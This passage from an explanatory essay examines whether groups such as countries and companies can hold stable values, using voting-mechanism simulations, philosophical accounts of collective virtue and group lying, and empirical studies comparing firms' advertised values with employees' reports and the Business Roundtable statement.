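| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, and a system of payments removes any advantage in lying. The country then chooses the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Adding many functions of this form gives another function of the same form, so the country behaves exactly like one agent whose utility is the total. The small error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The country's aim may differ from that of every citizen, since each may care only about their own utility.

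In median voting, the country adopts the median level its citizens vote for. The results need not fit a utility function of the chosen form, but the one-agent model's error was still 88.6 per cent below the baseline's. A likely reason is that many citizens near the middle want similar levels, so a modest change in preferences shifts the outcome only slightly, even if a different person ends up in the middle.

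The random dictator mechanism draws one citizen at random from each country, and those five people's preferences determine the outcome. The one-agent model did worse than the baseline under this mechanism. Jørgensen and colleagues say only that the translation is difficult to learn, but their set-up suggests why. If we leave aside the world total, one citizen may want more than three times as much pollution as another in the same country. The interventions are small by comparison, because they lower *a* by at most 0.1 from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65. The outcome therefore depends mostly on who is drawn, which no fixed set of national preferences can predict. In each draw, the country acts on one person's coherent preferences, but it has no aim of its own that lasts from one draw to the next.

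The result for median voting is weaker evidence than the table suggests. For any five pollution levels, there is a set of national preferences that would produce them. The network could output new preferences for every intervention, so with enough training it could fit almost any rule that leads to a definite result, whether or not the country was unified in any other sense. A harder test would keep one country's citizens the same, change those of the other countries, and check whether the same national preferences still predicted the first country's response. Jørgensen and colleagues use trials of this kind to estimate part of the model, but the errors they report come from trials in which citizens everywhere changed at once. They present the simulation as an illustration and a proof of concept. The result for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting doesn't depend on the simulation, because the algebra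 already shows that the country acts as one agent.

### What a good prediction leaves open

A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent to everything cannot choose wrongly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a non-triviality condition, which requires the agent's policy to differ between at least two contexts. This excludes the lectern, but a committee that changed its policy haphazardly would still qualify as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. The better reason to reject that description, which the researchers also give, is that it makes no prediction that could turn out false.

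Even an informative utility function is rarely the only one that fits a group's behaviour. In the pollution model, doubling all three numbers in a country's utility function leaves its behaviour unchanged, so its behaviour cannot show how much it cares in absolute terms. This matters little for values, because the ratios between the numbers still show how much weight the country gives one consideration relative to another.

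The ambiguity is a bigger problem when the rival descriptions name different aims. Suppose ACME's customers would leave if it ever lied to them. A company that valued honesty for its own sake and a company that valued only sales would then behave alike, and either description would predict well what ACME does. A model of ACME as an agent that aims at honesty could therefore be accurate without showing whether ACME values honesty for its own sake or only as a means to sales.

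An interpretationist can reply that the two companies would behave differently if customers stopped noticing lies, and that this difference is what it means to value honesty for its own sake. The causal version helps here because it requires the right response in every context, not just in the current market. Dennett adds that rival interpretations become harder to sustain as a system gains more ways of learning about the world and acting on it. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little about it ties its states to heat. If it could also hear complaints about the cold, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts, far fewer interpretations would fit. A large company has many more ways of learning and acting than that. Where two interpretations still predict behaviour equally well, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which is correct.

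This reply is convincing for aims that would lead to different behaviour in some possible situation, but an investigator may never see that situation. Jørgensen and colleagues could change the citizens' preferences as often as they liked, but nobody can rerun ACME's last ten years with less attentive customers. Their models also describe settled states, in which every policy already fits the others, and leave out how members learn or change their strategies. A group can therefore pass the test today and later lose its aim as its members adapt to one another.

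## What keeps a value in place in an organisation

Suppose ACME has warned its customers about every faulty batch of steel additive for thirty years, even when it lost orders by doing so. Everyone who worked there at the start has since left. If this habit is honesty, it has outlasted the people who first practised it, and something must have passed it on to their successors.

Diamantis (2019), in *The Law’s Missing Account of Corporate Character*, looks to the organisation itself for what keeps a value in place. He argues that a corporation's character depends on all the organisation-level features that lead its employees to behave in predictable ways when the occasion arises. His interest is legal, and American federal law treats an employee's act as the corporation's if it falls within the scope of the job and the employee meant it partly to benefit the corporation. For legal purposes,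 then, an honest corporation is one whose employees tend to tell the truth at work. John Hasnas has suggested that a corporation's character would then be the same as its employees' character.

### Why an honest firm needs more than honest people

Diamantis accepts that a small firm may be honest with its customers simply because the one person who runs its sales is honest. But the people who might apply to a large firm like ACME vary in how honest they are. If ACME hired without regard to honesty, dishonest people would join and it would soon stop being reliably truthful. So even if ACME tells the truth only because its staff are honest, it needs a way to find honest people, and its hiring practices are not a trait of any employee.

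How the staff behave at home also matters little. Diamantis imagines a company whose employees cheat on their partners and steal from church collection plates at weekends but tell the truth at work. The company is honest, provided that something about it makes them behave differently there. Collins, in *Corporate Vice*, adds the opposite case, in which people who are scrupulously honest in private keep home and work so separate that their company is dishonest.

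Some traits cannot pass from employees to a company, because they depend on whose interests are at stake. A selfish person puts her own interests far above other people's. A company full of selfish people would probably work badly, since each would pursue something different, but their selfishness would not make the company selfish. A selfish company needs employees who put the company's interests far above everyone else's, and these employees may be self-sacrificing, like a salesman who gives up his weekends to hide a faulty batch and gains nothing by it.

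The argument from selfishness is the hardest for Hasnas to answer, because it holds however the company chooses its staff. But it applies only to traits that involve a contrast between oneself and others, and honesty is not obviously one of them. An individualist can also reply that the selfish company is nothing more than its loyal employees. That may be so, but someone who tried to explain the company's conduct by looking for selfish people in it would not find any.

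### How a habit passes to new staff

Besides choosing whom to hire, ACME can change how its staff behave. Training can make a practice so routine that nobody considers an alternative. Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, imagines four soldiers on a night watch who each look in a different direction because that is how they learned to keep watch. New staff at ACME might learn to test a batch and write to the customer in the same unreflective way.

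Pay and promotion affect what people are inclined to do. Diamantis describes a company that rewards its employees for pro bono work (free professional work for people who need it). Its employees will probably do more of it, and the company is to that extent more charitable. ACME could likewise promote managers who report faults early. It could also check more shipments, so that anyone who hid a fault would be more likely to be caught and penalised.

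Limits on access work more directly. Employees who cannot get into customers' accounts cannot misuse them, whatever they would like to do. If ACME's laboratory sends its results straight to the customer, no sales manager can hold them back. Such a limit depends very little on the people it constrains, so it survives a change of staff better than training does. It also gives the least evidence of what those people would do without it.

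Shared expectations can keep a practice going even if nobody likes it. Collins uses Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that most people around them follow it and that most people around them think they ought to. In Collins's example of overwork, employees may stay late because they believe their colleagues do so and expect it, while each of them wishes the expectation did not exist. The norm is ruthless even though the people who follow it are not. It can also reinforce itself, since a newcomer who stays late to fit in gives the next newcomer more evidence that staying late is normal and expected.

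A norm of candour could survive at ACME in the same way, but it would be vulnerable to changes in what people believe about one another. If a few admired managers hid faults and everyone knew it, employees who still preferred candour might give it up.

Social pressure can keep a value in place without much formal structure, as in Lahroodi's example of a closed-minded church committee. Its members are all open-minded about gay rights, but they keep quiet at meetings because they want to appear loyal to the church's position or fear how powerful people outside the room would react. Replacing them with other open-minded people would change nothing if the newcomers feared the same reaction.

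Fricker thinks the example refutes only the simplest summative account. A more careful summativist can say that each member becomes closed-minded during meetings, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of these lapses. She prefers the example of the committee of an amateur dramatics society, which fills the town hall and all the nearby parking spaces every Thursday evening. As local residents, the committee's members would not miss the society. As committee members, they have committed themselves to its survival, and they know what attitude that task requires of them. Fricker calls these different roles a person's practical identities, a term she takes from Christine Korsgaard. The members have no devotion to the society apart from their role in the group, so the committee's devotion cannot be a sum of attitudes they hold independently of it.

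### What would make ACME honest

These mechanisms explain how a group's pattern of conduct can last, but lasting is not enough to make it a virtue. Philosophers disagree about what else the group needs.

Fricker requires a joint commitment to a good end and reliable success in achieving it. For virtues such as compassion, which depend on motive, the members must commit to the end because it is good. For virtues that are more like skills, they need only commit to the end and to a good way of reaching it. The soldiers on the night watch are vigilant if they commit to keeping a lookout and reliably do so, whatever their motives. Fricker places honesty among the skill-like virtues, so on her account ACME is honest if the people who deal with customers are jointly committed to telling them the truth and regularly succeed.

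This seems to require every member to take part. Fricker relaxes the requirement by distinguishing members who care about the end from "passengers", who merely go along with it. A whole committee can consist of passengers. She imagines an appointments committee at an institution with effective procedures for equal opportunities, where a commitment to equal opportunity comes with the job. None of the members cares much about it in private, but they follow the procedures in the right spirit, and she thinks it would be churlish to deny that the committee is virtuous. "Stowaways", who do not even go along, are not party to the commitment. If a committee has any stowaways, the virtue strictly belongs to the other members, not to the committee as a whole.

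A commitment that comes with the job could explain why ACME's honesty survives a change of staff. But Collins objects that employees of large firms very rarely make joint commitments, let alone commitments to show a certain character together, because many are too alienated from their work. De Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, also considers virtues based on joint commitments unstable, and gives organisational routines a larger part in his account. If new employees at ACME commit themselves simply by accepting a contract, the contract and the procedures seem to explain most of why the firm stays honest.

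Baddorf and McKay do not require the commitment. They ask only for a lasting disposition that imitates a personal virtue in its role and its content. ACME's practice plays the role that honesty plays in a person, since it corrects false beliefs even when silence would be more profitable. It also has the right content, since it is about what customers know. A company without a mind can meet the content condition because things without minds can take their content from thoughts. The written sentence "All men are mortal" has the same content as the thought, and a policy on faulty batches can be about customers in the same way.

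The two accounts can disagree about a jury of biased people who reach a fair verdict because their biases cancel out. Fricker denies that such a jury has the virtue of fairness, because nothing in it responds to the demands of fairness. Baddorf and McKay agree if the biases cancel out by accident. But if the legal system reliably puts together such juries, they count the fairness as a virtue, though they are unsure whether it belongs to the jury or to the legal system. Likewise, ACME might always pair an over-optimistic salesman with an over-suspicious inspector, so that customers receive accurate reports even though both employees are unreliable. Baddorf and McKay could call this honesty, but Fricker presumably could not unless the salesman and inspector were also committed to accuracy.

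Collins agrees that a company can have a trait that none of its staff shows, even at work. She describes a company in which one employee is forgetful at work, another is miserly and another is selfish. Combined with the company's procedures, these faults make the company callous, although nobody in it is callous. Other combinations of faults could have produced the same callousness, so she argues that the company's trait is not identical to any one combination. She locates such traits in a company's lines of reporting, decision procedures, emotions and ethos, which includes unspoken assumptions about what people can say. On this view, ACME's honesty might lie partly in the laboratory's right to contact customers and partly in the fact that nobody at a meeting would dare suggest delaying a warning.

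Collins also argues that whether an organisation's trait is a virtue depends on the human good that its type of organisation serves. A school might serve knowledge, a bank autonomy, by providing financial security, and a casino play. A casino becomes vicious when it fosters addictions that are nothing like play. Collins does not let companies define their own purposes, because they could then hardly fail to live up to them. If ACME's additives serve people by making buildings safe, its candour about faulty batches is a virtue for that reason. This standard determines whether a trait is good, not whether the company has it, so a company could firmly hold a value that makes it worse.

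Kaeslin (2024), in *Virtuous Collective Attention*, tries to explain the reliability that Fricker requires. She finds in Aristotle a distinction between what people commit themselves to, what they are inclined to do and what they do. Someone who has resolved to eat healthy food but longs for sweets may stick to the resolution through self-control. A virtuous person is already inclined to eat the healthy food, so their conduct is more stable. A group has no appetites to train, but Kaeslin argues that policies, rules and procedures do for a group what trained desires do for a person.

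Kaeslin also attaches commitments to roles rather than to the people who fill them. ACME's quality manager has a duty to warn customers, and whoever takes the post takes on the duty. If the manager is ill, a rule determines who sends the letter. The commitment therefore does not depend on what the present staff care about. If ACME had an enthusiastic team but no procedure, its customers would hear about faults only while the enthusiasm lasted. Kaeslin claims that without procedures a group would not act well even most of the time, but she does not claim that procedures guarantee good conduct.

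She considers an obvious counterexample, a group of friends who have cleaned their neighbourhood's streets every week for twenty years without any written rules. She says that the group will need policies if strangers replace the friends, but that if it admits only friends, or expects newcomers to become friends, then friendship has become its way of institutionalising the commitment. This answer saves the theory, but if friendship counts as an institution, almost anything that keeps a group steady might count too. The claim that virtuous groups must be institutionalised then comes close to being true by definition.

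These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Baddorf and McKay describe what a group trait has to be like but say little about what maintains it, which Collins, Kaeslin and Diamantis try to explain. The main disagreement is about the role people play. Fricker holds that rules and structures are only a skeleton, and that an institution has virtues or vices only when people bring it to life. A child protection service with no way of passing on cases when a social worker falls ill may be badly designed, but on her view the design itself is not negligent. Collins thinks a structure can contain a vice even if nobody who works within it is vicious. Fricker seems right that a good manual in a locked drawer does not make ACME honest. But the manual only has to guide what people do, whether or not they admire it.

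### Cordell's objection

Sean Cordell denies that any of this gives a group virtues of its own. He accepts that the night watch's vigilance is not a sum of what the soldiers care about off duty, but he thinks it may still consist of what each soldier is committed to on duty, as a member of the watch. An individual's commitment can concern a group without belonging to the group. A relay runner can commit herself to her team only because teams and relay races exist, yet the commitment is hers. On Cordell's view, ACME's employees have the virtue of being honest in their jobs, and some useful company procedures help determine what that honesty requires, but ACME has no additional honesty of its own.

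He presents his opponents with a dilemma, which Baddorf and McKay restate in a more general form. If a virtue requires the capacity to reflect on its value, a company seems unable to have one unless it has a mind. If a virtue doesn't require this capacity, a company's supposed virtues may be too unlike a person's to count as virtues, and we should call them desirable structural features instead.

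Baddorf and McKay reply that even if companies cannot reflect, they may still be much closer to people than to knives, which have good qualities such as sharpness but nothing resembling beliefs or aims. They add that companies may be able to reflect through their members. When ACME's directors discuss why customers ought to hear about faults, their thinking could serve as the company's reflection on its own honesty. The directors would still have only part of the virtue, because other parts lie in rules, computer systems and other people's work. *Do Collective Epistemic Virtues have to be Scaled-Up Individual Virtues?* (2021) suggests another reply, that group virtues may be a different kind of thing and need not resemble personal ones. Baddorf and McKay also leave room for "alien" virtues that have no close human counterpart. But the less a company's honesty resembles a person's, the less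 reason we have to admire the company for it as we would admire a person.

Cordell also thinks that talk of group character can get in the way of reform. If a group has a reputation for sexism, someone who wants to end it must find out which rules are sexist, who introduced them, who ignores the problem and who resists. Calling the whole group sexist does not distinguish between these. Baddorf and McKay answer that people who learn they belong to a vicious organisation have a stronger motive to change it than people who learn only that it has a feature with bad effects. They add that many combinations of people and rules can produce the same trait, so it makes sense to decide first what the group should be like and then look for a combination that achieves it.

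Cordell is more convincing about reform, since nobody can retrain a trait without knowing what sustains it. His analysis is less convincing for Collins's callous company, where no employee is callous even at work. He can call the callousness a structural fault, but then the two sides disagree about little except whether to call it a "vice". Having a value also requires less than having a virtue. If ACME's rules and its employees' conduct at work together give the truth a stable weight in its decisions, even when this is to its disadvantage, ACME has the disposition in question, whether or not it deserves admiration for it.

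### Whether circumstances matter more than character

All these theories assume that stable dispositions exist. Situationists, such as the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman, doubt this even for individual people. They think small features of a situation explain conduct better than character does. Diamantis describes some of their best-known evidence, an experiment Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. Some people found money in a public telephone and others did not. Moments later, an accomplice of the experimenters dropped papers nearby. Those who had found money were significantly more likely to stop and help.

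Defenders of character reply that such experiments are highly artificial, and that we all know some people who are reliably helpful and others who are not. Situationists answer that if a coin can determine whether someone helps, a trait of helpfulness explains very little. Diamantis thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The experiment shows that a trivial event can change what people do in the next few minutes. It did not follow the same people over months, so it cannot show whether some help more often than others across many situations, as a character trait would predict.

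Situationism about people challenges the idea that firms have character, but it could also make that idea easier to believe. An employee's workplace is a large part of her situation. If circumstances strongly affect conduct, an organisation that controls its employees' circumstances may be able to keep their conduct steady even if their own characters are weak. ACME, for example, can make sure that a warning letter goes out whatever mood its employees are in.

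But circumstances affect how organisations behave too. De Rooij extends the situationist challenge to group agents and considers how group dynamics influence the people in them. In Lahroodi's committee, for example, the presence of a few colleagues is enough to silence open-minded people. ACME might likewise report faults promptly in an ordinary month but delay its reports in the last week of the financial year, in which case it would have a narrower trait than honesty. Baddorf and McKay point out that almost everyone in the debate about individuals now accepts that personal traits are less broad and stable than people tend to suppose. Groups may therefore need less consistency than we might expect to match individuals. The comparison is fair, but it lowers the standard for both and does not show that any particular company meets it.

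Diamantis says that a growing body of evidence confirms that workplaces affect how employees behave, citing mainly work on corporate culture by organisational theorists and legal scholars. Fricker gives a more detailed example, the official inquiry into how London's Metropolitan Police handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed by a group of white teenagers in April 1993. The inquiry's 1999 report called the force institutionally racist, meaning that it had collectively failed to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, and that this failure showed in its processes, attitudes and behaviour. The force's Commissioner had feared that the public would take such a finding to mean that most officers were racists.

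According to the report, officers at the scene did not follow up what Duwayne Brooks told them. Brooks, Lawrence's friend, had been attacked alongside him and knew where the attackers had last been seen, but nobody suggested taking him along to search for them. The force's Black Police Association told the inquiry about an occupational culture that officers absorbed at work. Fricker adds that the pressure to go along with a racist "canteen culture" falls on black members of a group as well as white ones, and that refusing can take courage.

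The inquiry gives good reason to think that the failures went beyond a few bad officers, but it cannot show how much the force changed its recruits, because a police force may also attract, or fail to reject, people who are already prejudiced. The same uncertainty applies to any company with a reputation for honesty. Researchers could separate a workplace's influence from its selection of staff only by following people from before they joined, or by randomly assigning similar employees to different rules and rewards. Either mechanism could keep ACME honest for another thirty years, but selection could fail if the company has to hire quickly, and the influence of its rules could fail if somebody rewrites them.

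## Stated values and actual conduct

ACME could warn its customers about faulty batches for thirty years without ever writing down that it values honesty. Most large companies do publish statements of their values, and outsiders usually read these long before they see how the company behaves. If ACME's directors agree to announce that it values honesty, they may be describing a real disposition, lying, or just choosing words that customers like. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that some of the best-known accounts of group attitudes give no way to tell these cases apart.

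### Whether a group can lie about what it believes

In Lackey's main example, as Oxford University Press relates it on its blog, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all accept the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful to health. The company then makes this claim in its advertisements and defends it against objections.

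This looks like a plain case of lying. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey holds that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends the statement to deceive people. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), Lackey calls Gilbert's account of group belief the joint acceptance account. But that account seems to turn the directors' agreement into the company's sincere belief, which would mean that Philip Morris was mistaken rather than lying.

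Lackey has a similar example about bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. She imagines that BP's executives, criticized for the chemicals they are using to disperse an oil spill, agree that the chemicals are safe. They have not checked, because they only want to protect the company's money and reputation. On the joint acceptance account, the claim again counts as a sincere belief.

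Both examples depend on people being able to agree to accept a claim for any reason, including profit. But a person cannot come to believe that smoking is harmless just by deciding that the belief would be profitable. One review of *The Epistemology of Groups* notes that the freedom to choose what to accept makes a group's beliefs and lies function the same way, and that accounts based on voting on premises face similar problems. If a board believes whatever follows from its votes on the premises, as in Pettit's workshop, the directors can produce the belief they want by voting for premises they think are false.

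Lackey's solution is that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, do not seriously conflict. The operative members are those with authority over the matter, such as the directors of Philip Morris. The directors all think smoking is dangerous, for the same scientific reasons, so the company believes it too and its advertisements are lies. BP's reassurance about the chemicals is bullshit rather than a lie, because its executives have no belief about them and so neither does BP.

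She adds the condition about reasons because members who agree for wildly conflicting reasons cannot use their shared belief to work out what the group should do next. *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation* questions whether this should stop us from attributing a belief to the group. An anti-vaccination group might well believe that a vaccine does not prevent serious illness, even if its members have incompatible theories about why.

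*On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that the condition in Lackey's account could also let dishonest groups evade the charge of lying, which she wants to prevent. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all thought smoking was dangerous, but for contradictory reasons. On her account, the company would have no belief on the matter, so it would not be lying when it denied the danger.

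Her account also conflicts with Pettit's conclusion about the workshop. All three workers think they should not buy the safety device, so on her account the workshop cannot believe that it should, whatever their votes on the premises imply.

Defenders of joint acceptance can dispute Lackey's description of Philip Morris. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer, 2022) argues that her argument from group lies is not decisive. One possible reply is that the directors agreed on what the company would say without committing themselves to believe it as a body. Suppose a director warns at a board meeting that cancer patients may sue. If the board were jointly committed to believing that smoking is harmless, the others could rebuke him for breaking that commitment. They would more likely ask the lawyers how much money to set aside, which suggests that they had made no such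 commitment.

Lackey could change the example so that the directors keep up the pretence in the boardroom too, perhaps because they fear that a court will read the minutes. They would then have to prepare for lawsuits without mentioning why. The reply would still be fairly convincing, because a claim that the directors ignore whenever they make plans is unlikely to be what the company believes. But the reply would now depend on how the company uses the claim, and not just on what the members have agreed to accept.

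### Lies, bullshit and sincere mistakes about values

Joint acceptance is even less sufficient for a value, since ACME's directors could agree that honesty is important and then ignore it, and the workers could do the same with their resolution on safety. Lackey's appeal to operative members cannot settle the matter either, because it identifies what ACME believes about its values, and the directors can be wrong about how their company behaves.

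ACME lies about its values if its directors know that sales always come first but say otherwise to win customers. It bullshits if the people who write its values statement never ask how the company makes its decisions. This is probably more common than lying, since the staff who write such statements seldom decide whether to ship a batch of doubtful quality. ACME can also sincerely claim a value it lacks if everyone assumes that someone else is acting on it.

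In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how such a gap can become a normal part of an organisation. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and job titles because outsiders see these as signs of a properly run organisation, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation without them looks negligent and may lose support. But rules adopted for this reason often get in the way of the work, and different outsiders want different rules. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means separating their formal policies from their daily practice.

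This could explain why ACME publishes an environmental policy and then ignores it. Its bank and its largest customers expect such a policy, so ACME appoints an environmental officer to write one. The production managers still choose chemicals by price and assume that protecting the river is her job. Meyer and Rowan add that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. At ACME, nobody checks the chemicals against the policy, because doing so would embarrass colleagues who all seem to be doing their jobs.

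In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson argues that organisations facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people by what they say, others by what they decide and others by what they do. ACME's chairman might promise local residents a clean river, its board might vote to install a filter in three years, and its plant might keep running as before, which pleases the shareholders. Brunsson regards this as more than a failure to carry out decisions. The promise and the vote make it easier to go on polluting, because residents who have won a promise tend to stop complaining.

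These theories lead to different predictions. If policy and practice are merely decoupled, we can infer little about a company's conduct from the values it professes. If companies profess values to make up for bad conduct, those that profess a value most loudly should, on average, practise it less than others.

### How a professed value can become real

More hopefully, people may hold a company to what it says. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) consider a firm with a reputation for excellent customer care. Its staff can save effort by giving slightly worse service. This is difficult to prevent by contract because it is hard to prove and does no immediate harm to the firm's reputation.

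Declaring customer care to be a value could help a firm attract and keep people who share that value. It could also make clear to employees that they may not trade good service for a larger profit, and make a social norm of customer care easier to establish. No court will punish an employee for a bad attitude towards customers, but colleagues can notice it and shun him. Guiso and colleagues add that such a norm will last only if the firm's leaders follow it too.

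A group's freedom to choose what it accepts, which Lackey treats as a defect in an account of belief, can help the group acquire values. ACME's directors can commit the company to honesty before it is honest. An engineer who sees a misleading letter to a customer can then object that it goes against the company's stated values. If the sales manager rewrites the letter, honesty has begun to affect what ACME does. At first he may only want to avoid an argument, but if he and his successors start to write accurate letters before anyone objects, the directors' statement has helped to make honesty one of the company's values.

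All of this depends on somebody objecting. If Brunsson is right, the statement may instead satisfy the people who would otherwise have complained. Neither outcome is inevitable, so it helps to look at what happens across many companies.

### What companies advertise and what their employees see

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) compared companies' websites with employee surveys in *The Value of Corporate Values*, an earlier draft of the same research. Of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, 85 per cent listed corporate values on their websites. The researchers sorted the words used into nine groups. About 80 per cent of the companies advertised a value in the innovation group, and 70 per cent advertised one in the integrity group, which also included honesty, ethics and trust.

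The surveys came from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers. Employees rated statements about their company from 1 to 5, and the researchers matched these statements to the nine groups. For safety, they used ratings of "This is a physically safe place to work". They had both kinds of data for 197 companies. The correlations below would be 1 if advertised values and employees' ratings matched perfectly, and 0 if they were unrelated.

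| Value | Correlation between advertising it and employees' rating of it |
|---|---|
| Teamwork | 0.12 |
| Respect | 0.03 |
| Communication | 0.03 |
| Hard work | 0.03 |
| Citizenship | 0.02 |
| Safety | −0.01 |
| Integrity | −0.02 |
| Quality | −0.07 |
| Innovation | −0.08 |

With 197 companies, a correlation has to be at least about 0.14 in either direction for the usual statistical test to distinguish it from zero, and none of these is that large. Even the teamwork correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that advertised teamwork also scored slightly higher on everything else. The researchers considered whether managers might share the advertised values but fail to pass them on to their staff. They found the same lack of correlation among managers alone.

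Guiso and colleagues also suggest that some firms advertise safety to cover up a bad record, which is close to Brunsson's idea. This would produce a negative correlation, but the correlation for safety is practically zero. The results fit decoupling better, though a mix of sincere firms and firms covering up a bad record could also produce them.

The data have weaknesses that could hide a real connection. Companies apply to take part in the survey, so those that treat their employees badly are probably under-represented. Employees' answers to different questions were so correlated that they seem to measure general contentment more than any particular value. A company may also practise teamwork without advertising it, because its customers do not care how its staff work together.

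Advertised values were somewhat related to what companies did. A company that spent an extra 10 per cent of its revenue on research and development was about nine percentage points more likely to advertise innovation. Spending is arguably better evidence of a value than employees' impressions are, because it shows what a company gives up for it. However, the group of words counted as innovation was very broad and included "growth", "pride" and "results".

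For MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, a later study, Donald Sull and colleagues compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with over 1.2 million employee reviews. Employees had posted the reviews voluntarily on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing employers, and the study drew them from a project called the Culture 500. According to the same magazine's *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies*, the project's companies employ 34 million people, equivalent to a quarter of private-sector employment in the United States.

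Sull and colleagues gave a value more weight when a company listed fewer values. Innovation counted for 25 per cent at the stockbroker Charles Schwab, which listed four values, but only 5 per cent at the mortgage lender Quicken Loans, which listed 19. They then ranked each company within its industry. To measure actual conduct, they calculated the share of reviewers discussing a value who spoke well of the company. Across nine common values, they found only very weak correlations between emphasis and practice. The correlations were negative for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity.

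These two sources of employees' opinions are very different, yet they give nearly the same answer. But both could miss an improvement if professing a value also raises people's expectations. Suppose ACME announces that it values honesty, and this makes its managers somewhat more honest. Employees who used to shrug at small deceptions may now object to them, which helps ACME's honesty, but they may also complain on Glassdoor, so ACME's score could stay the same or even fall.

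Both studies show that people can learn little from a company's website about how its employees see the company. Neither study followed companies before and after they adopted a statement, so the results do not rule out that publishing a value sometimes changes something.

### When managers' actions match their words

In the 2013 paper, Guiso and colleagues turned from the websites to whether it matters how honest employees think their managers are. They used responses from about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies to two statements, "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". For the listed companies, they compared the responses with Tobin's q, a firm's market value relative to the recorded value of its assets.

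Happy employees may rate everything highly, including their managers' integrity. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for employees' answers to a statement that had little to do with integrity. When they used the statement about physical safety, an increase of one standard deviation in the first measure of integrity went with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q. When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the figure was 0.47. The association was positive with both controls, but its size depended heavily on which one they used. The researchers also say the correlations do not prove that integrity causes success, since a profitable company may find it easier to keep its promises.

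Advertised values had no detectable connection with Tobin's q, profitability or the number of investor lawsuits, but customer satisfaction was higher at companies that advertised integrity. In the 2011 draft, the difference was about three points on a scale from 0 to 100, among the 106 companies with data. Guiso and colleagues suggest that companies may address these statements mainly to customers, but also that many of the statements may be empty, because it is easy to claim integrity on a website.

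Financial performance is a poor test of whether a value is real. If ACME loses orders whenever it reports a faulty batch, its honesty may lower its profits, but that would be no reason to call the honesty fake. Whether actions match words is a better test of sincerity, but it reveals little about which values a company has. A ruthless firm could score very well on it if its managers announced that they would dismiss the slowest tenth of the staff every year, and then did so. The other statement, about honest and ethical practices, comes closer to measuring the value itself, though most employees see only a small part of what their managers do.

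### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 chief executives who signed it promised to deliver value to all stakeholders, including employees, customers and local communities as well as shareholders. Luigi Zingales, one of the three economists who had studied advertised values, called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (Fortune, 2021).

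Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested the statement against more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed it. They reasoned that the documents from the next two years would change if the signatories meant to treat stakeholders differently, and would stay much the same if the statement was mostly for show.

They found that many of the companies updated their governance guidelines, which set out the principles a board should follow, but hardly any changed what they said about the company's purpose. Most of the updated guidelines reaffirmed shareholder primacy, the principle that directors should ultimately run a company for its shareholders. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, without using any measure of how stakeholders fared.

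Shareholders tried to hold the signatories to the statement by submitting more than forty proposals on how companies should put it into practice. Twenty-six companies responded, and all of them tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, recommended a vote against it, or both. Most said explicitly that signing the statement did not require any of the proposed changes, and none accepted that it required any change. This is direct evidence against the hope that institutions come to hold the values they profess because people insist on it, though two years is a short time and shareholders are not the people most likely to press for better treatment of employees.

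The documents are good evidence of what the companies thought they had promised, but weaker evidence of how they behaved. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a company can add stakeholders to its guidelines without treating anyone better, and by the same reasoning it could treat its employees better without changing its guidelines. A company might also have sincerely believed it already served its stakeholders well, and so denied that any change was needed.

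Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement as a meaningful signal. They point out that almost 70 per cent of the American public companies whose chief executives signed it are incorporated in Delaware, where the courts uphold shareholder primacy. The signatories therefore probably did not mean to reject that principle. Dammann and Lawrence read the statement as claiming that companies have a moral duty to protect stakeholders and that doing so is essential to shareholders' long-term wealth.

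They argue that signing was risky, because a chief executive who signs and then acts against the statement may face public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. The risk is greater for those who never intended to live up to the statement, so they should be less willing to sign. If so, investors can learn something about a chief executive's values from a signature, even though nobody can enforce the statement.

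To test this, Dammann and Lawrence used environmental, social and governance scores from the data company Refinitiv. In 2019, signatories already scored higher than other companies on human rights, resource use, emissions, and treatment of employees and communities. Signing also predicted high scores in most of these areas in later years, and further improvement in the scores for employees and communities.

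These results are more compatible with Bebchuk and Tallarita's than they first appear. A company that already treated its employees well could sign the statement truthfully and see no need to change its bylaws. Signing would then indicate better conduct without causing it. But Refinitiv's scores rely largely on what companies report about themselves, so a company that is good at producing policies and reports could sign the statement and score well without its workers noticing any difference.

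Dammann and Lawrence also looked at which companies ended their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories were slightly more likely to do so than other public corporations. Leaving a country is harder to fake than a good report because it usually means giving up revenue. However, well-known companies may have faced more public pressure to leave than obscure ones, so some signatories may have left because they feared a boycott rather than because they cared about human dignity.

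## How to tell commitment from compliance

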